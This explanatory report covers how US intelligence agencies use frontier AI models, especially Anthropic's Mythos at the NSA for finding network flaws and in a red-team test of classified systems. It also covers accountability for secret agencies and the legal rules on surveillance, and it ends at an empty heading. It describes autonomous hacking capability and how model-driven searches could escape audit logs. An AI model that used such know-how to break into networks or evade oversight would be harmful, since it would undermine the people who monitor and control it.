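# Intelligence agencies, frontier AI and the US-China race to superintelligence: who is accountable, and could the race be paused?

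## Who are the agencies and companies involved, and what does accountability mean here?

Intelligence agencies gather information that other governments want to keep hidden, protect their own government's secrets, and sometimes act covertly abroad. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. US agencies now use frontier models in their own work, help decide which new models need government scrutiny, and tell the president how close China is to the United States in AI development.

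Who is accountable for the agencies, which do nearly all of this work in secret? And what makes two rival states race towards more capable AI, or stop? These questions are connected because a secret estimate that the rival is close behind gives a government a reason to speed up, even if the estimate is wrong. If the two governments agreed to stop, each would rely on its own spies to check whether the other had stopped.

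### The agencies

The United States has eighteen intelligence organisations, known together as the intelligence community. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), is part of the defence department. It conducts signals intelligence, the interception of foreign calls, emails, data traffic and other electronic emissions, and defends the government's most sensitive networks. The easiest way to read a message is often to hack the machine that holds it, so the NSA has a direct interest in AI models that can find and exploit software flaws.

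The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is a civilian agency. Its officers recruit human sources abroad, its analysts write assessments using every kind of intelligence, and it carries out covert action when the president orders it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is mainly a police force under the Justice Department, but it also leads counterintelligence inside the country, which involves looking for foreign spies, including those who steal from companies. An AI developer in San Francisco that suspected a foreign agent among its staff would call the FBI, not the CIA.

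The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) sits above these agencies, coordinating their work and serving as the president's chief intelligence adviser, but does not command them day to day. Congress created the post in 2004, after the failures that preceded the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 2026, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the current DNI, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The official who oversees the estimates of Chinese progress therefore also leads a political body on AI. This does not necessarily bias the estimates, but Clayton is not a detached observer. After a White House lunch with technology executives, he told reporters that, on national security, the consensus was that American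 leadership in AI mattered most, as quoted in DNA India's *Trump renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

Britain's counterpart to the NSA is GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters. It works under the foreign secretary, intercepts signals and, through its National Cyber Security Centre, advises companies and public bodies on how to defend against hacking. It has shared intelligence with the Americans since the 1940s. China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) has a broader remit than any one of these Western agencies. It spies abroad, hunts spies at home and guards the Communist Party's hold on power, so its work overlaps with both the CIA's and the FBI's. China's military does much of the country's signals interception.

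### The companies and what they guard

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that executives of all five, along with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Trump himself signed a document about "super intelligence" that Trump posted in September 2026. Nvidia is included because its chips do much of the computing the developers depend on. China's best-known developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai.

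A model that led the field eighteen months ago may be unremarkable today, so any list of frontier models soon goes out of date. The US government has added a narrower category, the "covered frontier model". Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the NSA director decides whether a model has passed a classified threshold of hacking capability and so belongs in that category. A model could be at the frontier in mathematics or medicine and still fall outside it.

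Most developers closely guard their models' weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Training a frontier model takes vast computing power and a great deal of money, but copying its weights takes only a file transfer. Whoever holds a copy can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and keep using it indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall it. This is why the theft of weights worries counterintelligence officers more than the theft of most other company files.

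Some companies publish the weights of their models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, have released many open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify. Spies don't need to steal these weights, though the methods used to train the models may still be secret.

### Superintelligence in two senses

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) contrasts this with current models, which are extremely good at particular tasks but do not fit that description.

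Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. Trump proposed the name to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, arguing that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and a week later he signed an order directing the executive branch to adopt it. Stanciuc points out that neither the technology nor its legal definition changed. The US Code definition, which Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set, so it includes spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send Congress a new definition, and that deadline passed on 28 November.

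Companies can still say "AI" for now. After the November midterm elections, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The commission gave no immediate details, and a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

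The double meaning of "superintelligence" can do damage. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. In the government's sense of the word, he was boasting about leading in AI generally, with better products, more data centres and wider use. A rival who took the word in the researchers' sense would hear something far more alarming, the announcement of a race to build a system beyond human ability. The ambiguity also causes trouble in domestic law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties that Tom's Hardware compares to those for illegal nuclear weapons work. Under the government's present definition, that ban would also cover spam filters.

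When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to hold regular talks. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claimed that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China still says "AI", and its account of the agreement, summarised in NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, describes them as an AI dialogue. Asked about the difference, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed (Xinhua, 2026, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*). This sounds more like a polite way to avoid arguing about the term than an agreement to use it.

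### Why spy agencies care about these models now

Agencies have long used machine learning to translate, transcribe and sort what they intercept. General-purpose models that can also hack change what agencies can do, because few people have all the skills needed to break into a company's network. An attacker has to find a way in, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach the valuable data, and a failure at any point can end the attempt.

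In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and is not a spy agency, measured how many steps of an attack on a simulated network a model could complete without human help. The number of steps matters because a model that finds one flaw is a useful tool for a skilled hacker, while a model that can complete a whole intrusion begins to replace the hacker, and its owner can run many copies at once. Simulated networks are usually easier to attack than real ones, which may have defenders watching, so success in these tests is weaker evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded target.

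The same skill helps the NSA enter foreign networks and the MSS enter American ones. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by describing advanced AI as a source of both national strength and new security problems.

The agencies are already reorganizing. In a memorandum that same month, the president told them to buy AI faster and work more closely with companies, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). The NSA, which uses Anthropic's Mythos model, plans new "mission centers", including one for AI. An unnamed source said they are due to be fully operational in January 2027. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has publicly announced his agency's changes, including a single office to deal with industry.

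### Accountability as a relation

People use "accountability" to describe almost any kind of good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens likened the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition that can be checked against the facts. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a whole agency or a single official, and the forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist.

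Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely handing over information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anybody but still gets wrongs put right. The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. For example, auditors expose waste, and parliament then presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency. Similarly, inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, can investigate and recommend, but they need others to act.

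Transparency alone is not accountability. Publishing an AI strategy doesn't give anyone the job of questioning the CIA about it. Publication can give a forum the facts it needs, so Bovens calls openness a prerequisite for accountability rather than a form of it.

Legality also differs from accountability because it describes conduct rather than the relationship between an actor and those it answers to. An agency may obey the law for years without explaining itself to anybody, and it may also break the law and later answer for it fully in court. The gap between legality and accountability is wide for a new technology, since much conduct is lawful only because nobody has yet written a rule about it.

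In the American case, control by the president is easy to confuse with accountability. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, but control also includes orders, budgets and regulations, which direct conduct in advance without requiring anyone to explain their actions. A president who can dismiss the NSA director has a great deal of control over the NSA, and he acts as a forum when he demands an account from the director. But he cannot independently judge something he ordered himself, so that judgment requires a forum outside his chain of command.

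Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, a quality we praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold them to account. Officials tend to offer the virtue. In remarks that Collins quotes, Ratcliffe said of the CIA's plans, "We're going to take smart risks, we're going to experiment," and promised to correct course along the way. He may well mean it, but whether the CIA is accountable for those experiments depends on who outside the agency hears about the failures and what they can do about them.

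Accountability also depends on finding the right person to ask. This is hard in a large organisation, where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders struggle to tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors, because a company trains the model, agency engineers connect it to secret data, an analyst asks it a question, and a commander acts on the answer. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or every member, or each person for their own share. Spy agencies mostly put forward the head, so the director testifies and the officers who did the work stay anonymous.

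### What secrecy does to it

Bovens was writing about the European Union, whose officials mostly work in the open. In intelligence, secrecy obstructs the first stage, informing the forum, because the public cannot see the conduct. A few people with security clearances have to act for the public: members of the Senate and House intelligence committees, some judges, the inspectors general, and in Britain a committee of parliamentarians. They rely on the agency for most of their facts, and they can hardly ask about a programme they have never heard of. They also cannot take a classified briefing to an outside expert for a second opinion, which is a bigger problem than usual in AI because so much of the expertise is in private companies.

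Secrecy also makes judgement harder. Bovens describes political accountability as a chain in which officials answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to the voters. The American chain differs in its details but also ends with the voters, and secrecy badly weakens that last link. When a committee cannot publish its reasons, voters have no good way to tell whether it looked hard and found nothing wrong or never looked.

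The benchmark behind the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is secret, as heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* notes, so outsiders cannot judge whether the director set the threshold sensibly or applies it evenly to every company. There is a decent argument for this secrecy, because a published threshold would show hostile states which capabilities the NSA fears most and let developers tune models to land just under it. But secrecy would also hide a threshold set to favour one company or please the president, and only a forum with security clearances could find out whether that had happened.

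Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, so even a well-informed forum mostly responds after a mistake has been made. It affects future conduct mainly because officials who expect hard questions take more care. That may be enough for much of what an agency does. It is much less reassuring when a secret estimate overstates China's progress and both countries speed up before anyone can question it.

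## What do US intelligence agencies do with frontier models?

US officials say openly that the agencies use frontier models and want more of them, but they say much less about what the agencies use them for. Named officials have described fairly ordinary tasks, such as summarising reports. Nearly everything known about the use of the models for hacking comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

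### Reading, writing and targeting

Intelligence agencies intercept far more material than people can read, so translating and sorting it is an obvious use for a language model. A frontier model could translate a conversation, identify its subject and flag it for a linguist in one pass. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that his agency had used AI in various forms for decades, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. That history includes systems built long before today's general-purpose models, and Kosiba did not say which models the NSA currently uses, so his remark doesn't establish that the agency uses frontier models to process intercepts.

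The evidence that frontier models help draft analysis is firmer. According to CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA*, the Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that Anthropic's Claude condensed masses of information into shorter reports for analysts and helped plan logistics. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* also lists operational planning and cyber operations, but only as reported uses. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks.

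Searching an agency's whole store of data is a bigger step than summarizing documents an analyst already has. In a typical system, software finds the files that seem related to a question, and the model reads them and writes an answer. The analyst no longer needs to guess the right keyword and can make use of messages that nobody had time to read. This is part of why domestic surveillance became a sticking point between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The technology chief's description doesn't include this kind of search, and it is not publicly known how widely the agencies use it.

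The main evidence on targeting concerns Maven, a military system that helps to analyse intelligence and choose targets for air strikes. Drawing on a New York Times report, Antipov (2026) writes in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* that the military has stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven. The military also claims to have replaced Claude almost entirely with other frontier models. Unnamed sources have said that the Pentagon used Claude before and during the war with Iran, even after it had announced a ban on the company. Use in a war can mean anything from picking a target to scheduling fuel deliveries, so that claim alone is weak evidence about targeting.

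### Finding flaws, for defence and for attack

To find a flaw, a model can read a program's code, guess where a mistake might let an intruder in, write an input that should trigger the mistake, and run the program on that input to see whether it misbehaves. Exploiting the flaw takes more work, because the attacker has to turn that misbehaviour into control of the machine. The most valuable finds are "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

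Defenders and attackers search for software flaws in much the same way, but defenders report what they find to whoever can fix it, while attackers keep it secret and use it. The NSA does both jobs, and some of the software it protects on US government computers also runs in the countries it spies on. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency first tried Mythos, Anthropic's most capable hacking model, on its own systems and then on Microsoft's. If the NSA finds a flaw in a Microsoft product, it can report the flaw to make federal computers safer or keep it secret to break into foreign ones. An outsider who knew only that the NSA was testing Microsoft software could not tell which it intended.

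Defence also requires somebody to install the fixes, and fixes can break things. When part of the NSA's network failed in 2026, the NSA described the failure as a temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance. According to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, the director of national intelligence and several other sources traced the outage to the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language. Whether or not a model found those flaws, one that found hundreds more would give the agency's engineers much more patching to do.

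### The NSA and Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, arguing that its hacking ability made a wide release too dangerous. It gave access to about 40 organisations and named only 12. On 19 April, Axios cited two sources who said the NSA was using the model, one of whom said its use had spread more widely in the defence department. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with Mythos, but most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for weaknesses.

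On 4 June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to adapt its Mythos model and support its use. Other outlets repeated the story, sometimes in stronger terms than the evidence allowed. The full headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* named China and Iran as the targets, but the article said only that the NSA *could* use Mythos to break into networks there. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) treated any use of Mythos in offensive missions as unconfirmed.

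Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted by CPO Magazine, argues that embedded engineers are not unusual. Contractors with security clearances have always worked alongside the NSA's hackers, he says, and only the tool has changed. He is probably right about the working arrangements. But the NSA may depend more on Anthropic than it did on earlier contractors, because few people outside the company know how to adapt Mythos, and the agency cannot easily hire another firm to do it.

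In August, current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks. According to Defense One's summary of the report, the agency was also evaluating how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

This is stronger evidence than the June report because it describes something the NSA was doing rather than something it might do. It still isn't evidence of a break-in. A team can look for weaknesses using what it already knows about the software a foreign network runs, or it can probe the network itself, which is much closer to an operation. The published summaries don't distinguish between the two.

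The NSA is rebuilding its capacity for cyberattacks. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, has revived Tailored Access Operations, an elite hacking unit whose name the agency dropped in 2016, and the unit was due a large budget increase from 1 October, according to current and former officials cited in Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). The agency will have five new mission centres, covering AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. The hackers will report to the head of global intelligence rather than the head of AI. Rudd told senior staff that he might recruit these two heads from outside the agency.

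### Did Mythos break into almost all classified systems?

At a banking committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours." He named Rudd as his source.

The Economist repeated the remark three days later, and within about a week people on social media were claiming that Anthropic's model had hacked the NSA. The journalist who wrote the Economist article then publicly called that story false, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*. Mythos had been one of several tools in an authorised "red-team" exercise, in which an organisation's own testers attack its systems to find weak points. The journalist added that, according to a US official, Warner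 had misunderstood Rudd. Rudd had spoken of hours, not weeks, but about a test of internal networks.

An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, published by KIRO 7 as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. This did not mean the model could exploit them in that time, the official said. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

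So the claim shrank from breaking into almost everything to finding some flaws quickly. That is still serious for networks that hold the government's secrets, but it is hard to judge how serious, because the public doesn't know how many systems the testers tried or how long the same team would have needed without Mythos. It also depends on what access the testers started with. Red teams often begin with an ordinary employee's access to see how far an intruder could get, and a flaw that is easy to reach from there may be useless to a hacker in Beijing who has no way onto the network.

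More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the administration in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and weaponising them, but "not uniquely good". They weren't judging the classified test, and they had a reason to play down the danger, because they were asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. But many of them said they regularly used other models for security audits. If they are right, the test results may reflect the state of the classified networks as much as Mythos's abilities.

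Warner is one of the few people the NSA director briefs on such matters, and even he seems to have got the wrong impression, or at least to have passed one on. The public heard both the claim and the correction second-hand, and neither Warner's listeners nor the experts can read the test report.

### Three kinds of access

"We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August, without naming any company or saying whether the NSA had received an unreleased system. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a service that a company runs, installing a version inside a government environment, or receiving a model for security testing of classified networks. Each arrangement would let the company learn a different amount about the agency's work.

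When an agency uses a model on the company's servers, the company can in principle see the questions and answers, unless the contract or the design of the system prevents it. The questions alone may reveal what the agency is working on. A long series about one make of router, for example, would suggest interest in a network that uses it. After India's cyber emergency team received access to Mythos, a senior official said the team was keeping its experiments small because it feared exposing sensitive data on servers it did not control, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*.

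Running a copy of the model inside the government's own network solves most of that problem for the agency, because the company would normally see neither the questions nor the answers. But the company then loses its best way to notice misuse, and has to rely on the agency's account of how it uses the model. Engineers on site might see more, but their security clearances would forbid them to tell colleagues at headquarters much of it.

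Testing access is harder to categorize because it describes a purpose, and the model could run in either place. A company that helps with the test may learn what kinds of flaws its model found, and perhaps where. Anthropic presumably learned something like this from the exercise Warner described, though how much the agencies let it keep is unknown. This is separate from the government's pre-release tests of new models, in which officials examine the company's product.

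The NSA may well have more than one of these arrangements with the same company. When the government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, only parts of the agency lost access, judging by the title of DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

### The CIA and the other developers

The CIA has publicly described how it is reorganising to use AI, but has given little detail about what it uses AI for. According to Collins, it renamed its Directorate of Digital Innovation the Directorate of Mission Systems, removed offensive hacking and open-source intelligence from the directorate's remit, and will have it concentrate on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. The CIA's single office for industry, the Office of Corporate Partnerships, has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. These dealings are weak evidence that the CIA uses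 AI models from these companies, because Amazon and Google also sell cloud computing and Dell mainly sells hardware.

The defence department, which includes the NSA but not the CIA, has been more specific about its suppliers. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, including Anthropic. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Anthropic was not among them. Such agreements show that the models are allowed on secret networks, but not that NSA analysts have used them.

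OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers in August, a month after their public release, through a service authorised under FedRAMP, the government's scheme for vetting cloud products. This is the first kind of access, run by the company and open to federal bodies in general. Its availability doesn't mean that any spy agency has put secrets into it.

### The case for speed, and the human check

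The president's June memorandum also told the agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay. The practical reason, according to Kosiba, is that the transformative change lies in what the newest models can do. Ratcliffe argues that the CIA must excel at AI because each algorithmic decision affects America's strategic advantage. A former senior official quoted by Antipov described a complete withdrawal from Mythos as effectively unilateral disarmament.

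That last argument depends on Mythos having no substitute. If the experts who wrote to the administration are right, the NSA could give up Mythos and keep most of the capability by using a competitor's model. The memorandum also weakens the argument, since it encourages agencies to buy from several suppliers so as not to depend on one. The general case for speed still holds, at least for defence, because foreign hackers will use whatever models they can get, and an agency that waits a year for better models leaves its flaws open for that year. For attack, the argument supports having the capability, but it doesn't settle which networks the NSA should break into or how much of the job to leave to a model.

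Kosiba's answer to worries about haste is that people will stay responsible. He said the models' output will always require a human to "double-, triple-check" that the agency is complying with the law. He was referring to surveillance law and the NSA's internal rules, so his assurance covers legality but not accuracy.

He also did not explain how the checking would work when a model reads ten thousand intercepts to produce one page. An employee can confirm that every message cited on the page was lawful to collect and use. But unless the system also records what the model searched and set aside, the employee will have trouble spotting a search that should not have been run, or an omitted message that would have changed the conclusion.

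## What rules limit what the agencies may do with the models?

Kosiba's promise that staff will check and recheck a model's output assumes there are rules to check it against. Those rules consist of the law, presidential directives, and the conditions that the companies building the models write into their contracts. The law comes from the Constitution, Congress and the courts. The president or a successor can withdraw a directive at any time. A directive or a contract can be stricter than the law, but neither can allow an agency to do something illegal.

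Most of the relevant law was written before language models existed. It mainly controls how agencies obtain and share information, and puts far fewer limits on how they analyse what they already hold. That mattered less when agencies had to pay people to read the material, which restricted how much they could analyse.

### The Constitution and the surveillance act

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures, and it usually requires officials to get a judge's warrant before searching someone's home, papers or phone. It gives little or no protection to foreigners abroad, who are the agencies' main targets. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police needed a warrant to get a week or more of a suspect's location history from his phone company, because such a record reveals so much about a person's life. But the majority called its ruling narrow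 and did not address national security collection. The phone company had also been compelled to hand over the records, and the justices have never decided whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records from a willing seller.

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after investigations exposed decades of spying on domestic political groups. To wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government normally has to persuade a special court that the person is probably an agent of a foreign power.

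Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, the NSA picks foreigners outside the United States, and American communications companies must hand over those people's messages. The court approves the general procedures once a year and doesn't rule on each target. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, puts the number of targets at hundreds of thousands a year. Agencies may not target Americans this way, even indirectly. But an American's messages to a target end up in the database, and analysts can later search it for that American's name without a warrant.

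### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but collection continues because the statute allows it until the court's latest yearly approval ends on 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in late November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He wants Section 702 renewed soon because he fears that companies will start refusing to comply.

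Congress is mainly divided over searches for Americans. In April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the section until 2029. Its bill would require FBI lawyers to approve the bureau's searches for Americans and set criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. Reformers want these searches to require a judge's warrant instead. In early June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control on 3 January (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026).

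Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) predicts that the new majority will impose stronger warrant requirements, which is why Clayton, Ratcliffe and Attorney General Todd Blanche are pressing for a renewal before that majority takes office. Senator Warner thinks a renewal can pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill, and his Democratic colleague Dick Durbin doubts it can pass that year at all.

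When a language model is run over this database, it is hard in practice to decide what counts as a search. An analyst who types an American's name into a search box has clearly made a "query", which triggers the rules, but it is less clear whether using other tools counts as one. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the surveillance court, in a ruling still undisclosed, criticised the government for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging these as queries. Unlogged searches are left out of the audits and the yearly count. The article opposes the programme and acknowledges that few details of the ruling are available.

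A model could cause the same problem on a larger scale. If an analyst asks it to summarise a foreign official's contacts, the model might fetch and read forty messages from one American, though nobody typed that American's name. If the agency logs only the analyst's question, an auditor will never see that the model read those messages.

### Executive Order 12333

Much of the NSA's interception takes place abroad and outside FISA, under Executive Order 12333. Ronald Reagan signed the order in 1981, and later presidents have amended it. No court approves the targets, and a president can rewrite the order without Congress's approval.

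The order gives Americans some protection. Agencies may collect, keep and share information about them only under procedures that the attorney general has approved, and only if the information falls into a listed category, such as counterintelligence. Inside the United States, agencies must use the least intrusive methods feasible. Agencies other than the FBI may not gather foreign intelligence there to learn about Americans' domestic activities.

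One of the listed categories is publicly available information, which under the Pentagon's procedures includes information that the public can get "by subscription or purchase". That covers a newspaper behind a paywall. It might also cover a broker's file of phone movements, even though the broker may sell it only to selected customers and the people in it did not choose to publish their movements.

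### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Joe Biden's administration set detailed rules for AI in national security through National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), of 24 October 2024, and its companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework set out what agencies could not do with AI and what they could do only with precautions. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. He replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told agencies to adopt the newest models without delay.

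| Provision | NSM-25's framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine bans, including profiling people solely for exercising constitutional rights, inferring religion or politics from biometrics alone, and removing the human from nuclear decisions | No censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
| High-impact uses | Seven categories, such as classifying someone as a security threat, which required a risk assessment, realistic tests and monitoring | No such category; general testing for security and function |
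| Human oversight | Trained operators, steps against over-reliance on AI, clear human accountability for AI-based decisions | Systems must allow monitoring and correction; no rule on who reviews what |
| Inventory | A yearly list of high-impact uses for the national security adviser | None, though a later policy must include reporting requirements |
| Exceptions | One-year renewable waivers from safeguards, with a public yearly count | Waivers of up to one year to keep a company whose conduct conflicts with the policy |
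| Accountability | Designated oversight officials, misuse reports, procedures for whistleblowers | Commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for compliance |

Several of the 2024 bans added little to existing law. They barred agencies from "unlawfully" burdening free speech or "unlawfully" disadvantaging people by race or religion, which was already illegal. The ban on profiling people for exercising their rights applied only when that was the sole basis, so an agency with any second reason could argue that the ban did not apply.

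Other bans went further than the law. An agency could not circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output without warning readers. It could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless it had tested the system rigorously and put trained people in charge of the estimate. Trump's memorandum has no equivalent of either rule.

The new ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" is close to circular, because an agency breaches it only by doing something that another rule already forbids or that nobody has authorised. It therefore adds no protection where the law is permissive. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service. That criticism seems fair, at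 least on surveillance.

For an agency that hacks, losing the high-impact category may matter more than losing the bans. One of the seven categories covered malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that might make it spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure. The Biden rules allowed such software, but before using it, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and the ways it might fail, test it in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. NSPM-11 also requires rigorous testing, but mainly of whether a system is secure and does its job. It does not require anyone to weigh possible harm to outsiders.

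The reporting rules for waivers used to cover risky uses of AI and now cover the use of disfavoured suppliers, which shows how priorities have changed. Under Biden, an official who excused an AI system from a safeguard had to tell the national security adviser within three days. Under Trump, an agency head who makes an exception for a company that has repeatedly acted against the administration's policy has to report it within 30 days.

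The administration argues that the old rules were slow. In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier presidents for "undue bureaucracy" while rivals pressed ahead, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the new approach as a way to field the best systems and still use them responsibly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change more neutrally, as a move from governance first to adoption first. A full risk assessment would waste time for a tool that sorts computer logs, but the old framework reserved its heaviest requirements for high-impact uses and allowed waivers where a safeguard would get in the way of critical operations.

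The framework Trump abolished also had limits. Agencies had 180 days to start following its high-impact rules, so the deadline fell in April 2025, after he had taken office. Outsiders can't easily tell how faithfully agencies complied in the year or so that followed. The framework gave citizens no right to sue. Most of the reports it required went to agency heads or the White House, although oversight officials had to publish theirs as far as secrecy allowed.

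NSPM-11's "accountability" pillar relies even more heavily on the chain of command. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for respecting privacy and civil liberties, and each answers to a superior, up to the president. In Bovens's terms, this accountability stays inside the executive, with no outside forum to judge a practice the president wants. Congress and the courts keep their existing powers, but the memorandum gives them no new ones.

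### The policies still to come

NSPM-11 may seem sparse partly because Trump left the details to others. He gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to produce three documents: a policy for governing AI in national security systems, an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and a classified annex. Standard methods for testing AI systems and a joint strategy for managing their risks were due a month later.

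The governance policy matters most for intelligence work. Trump asked its drafters to stay close to the rules for civilian agencies, and gave as an example a budget office memorandum, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which requires chief AI officers and risk management for high-impact AI. Much of the Biden structure could therefore return under another name, although the drafters need to follow the civilian rules only "to the extent appropriate" and so could leave most of it out.

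The budget office shares the drafting with the Committee on National Security Systems. A companion directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), sets out how the committee works and defines the NSA director's role as "National Manager" for national security systems. The drafters must also consult the heads of the relevant intelligence agencies. This is sensible, since outsiders don't know how the systems work, but it means the NSA will help write the rules for its own use of AI.

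Neither the governance policy nor the revised weapons directive seems to have become public by early December. They may not be late, because officials can issue a policy on classified systems without announcing it, and the annex was always going to be secret.

The Pentagon has published detailed AI rules on a narrower subject, software development. The instruction took effect on 8 September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Programmers must treat code from a model as unverified, a person must approve AI-generated changes to any part that affects security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used. A comparable rule for intelligence analysis would let a reviewer see which model had read which files, and would do much to make Kosiba's triple check possible.

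### What the companies will not allow

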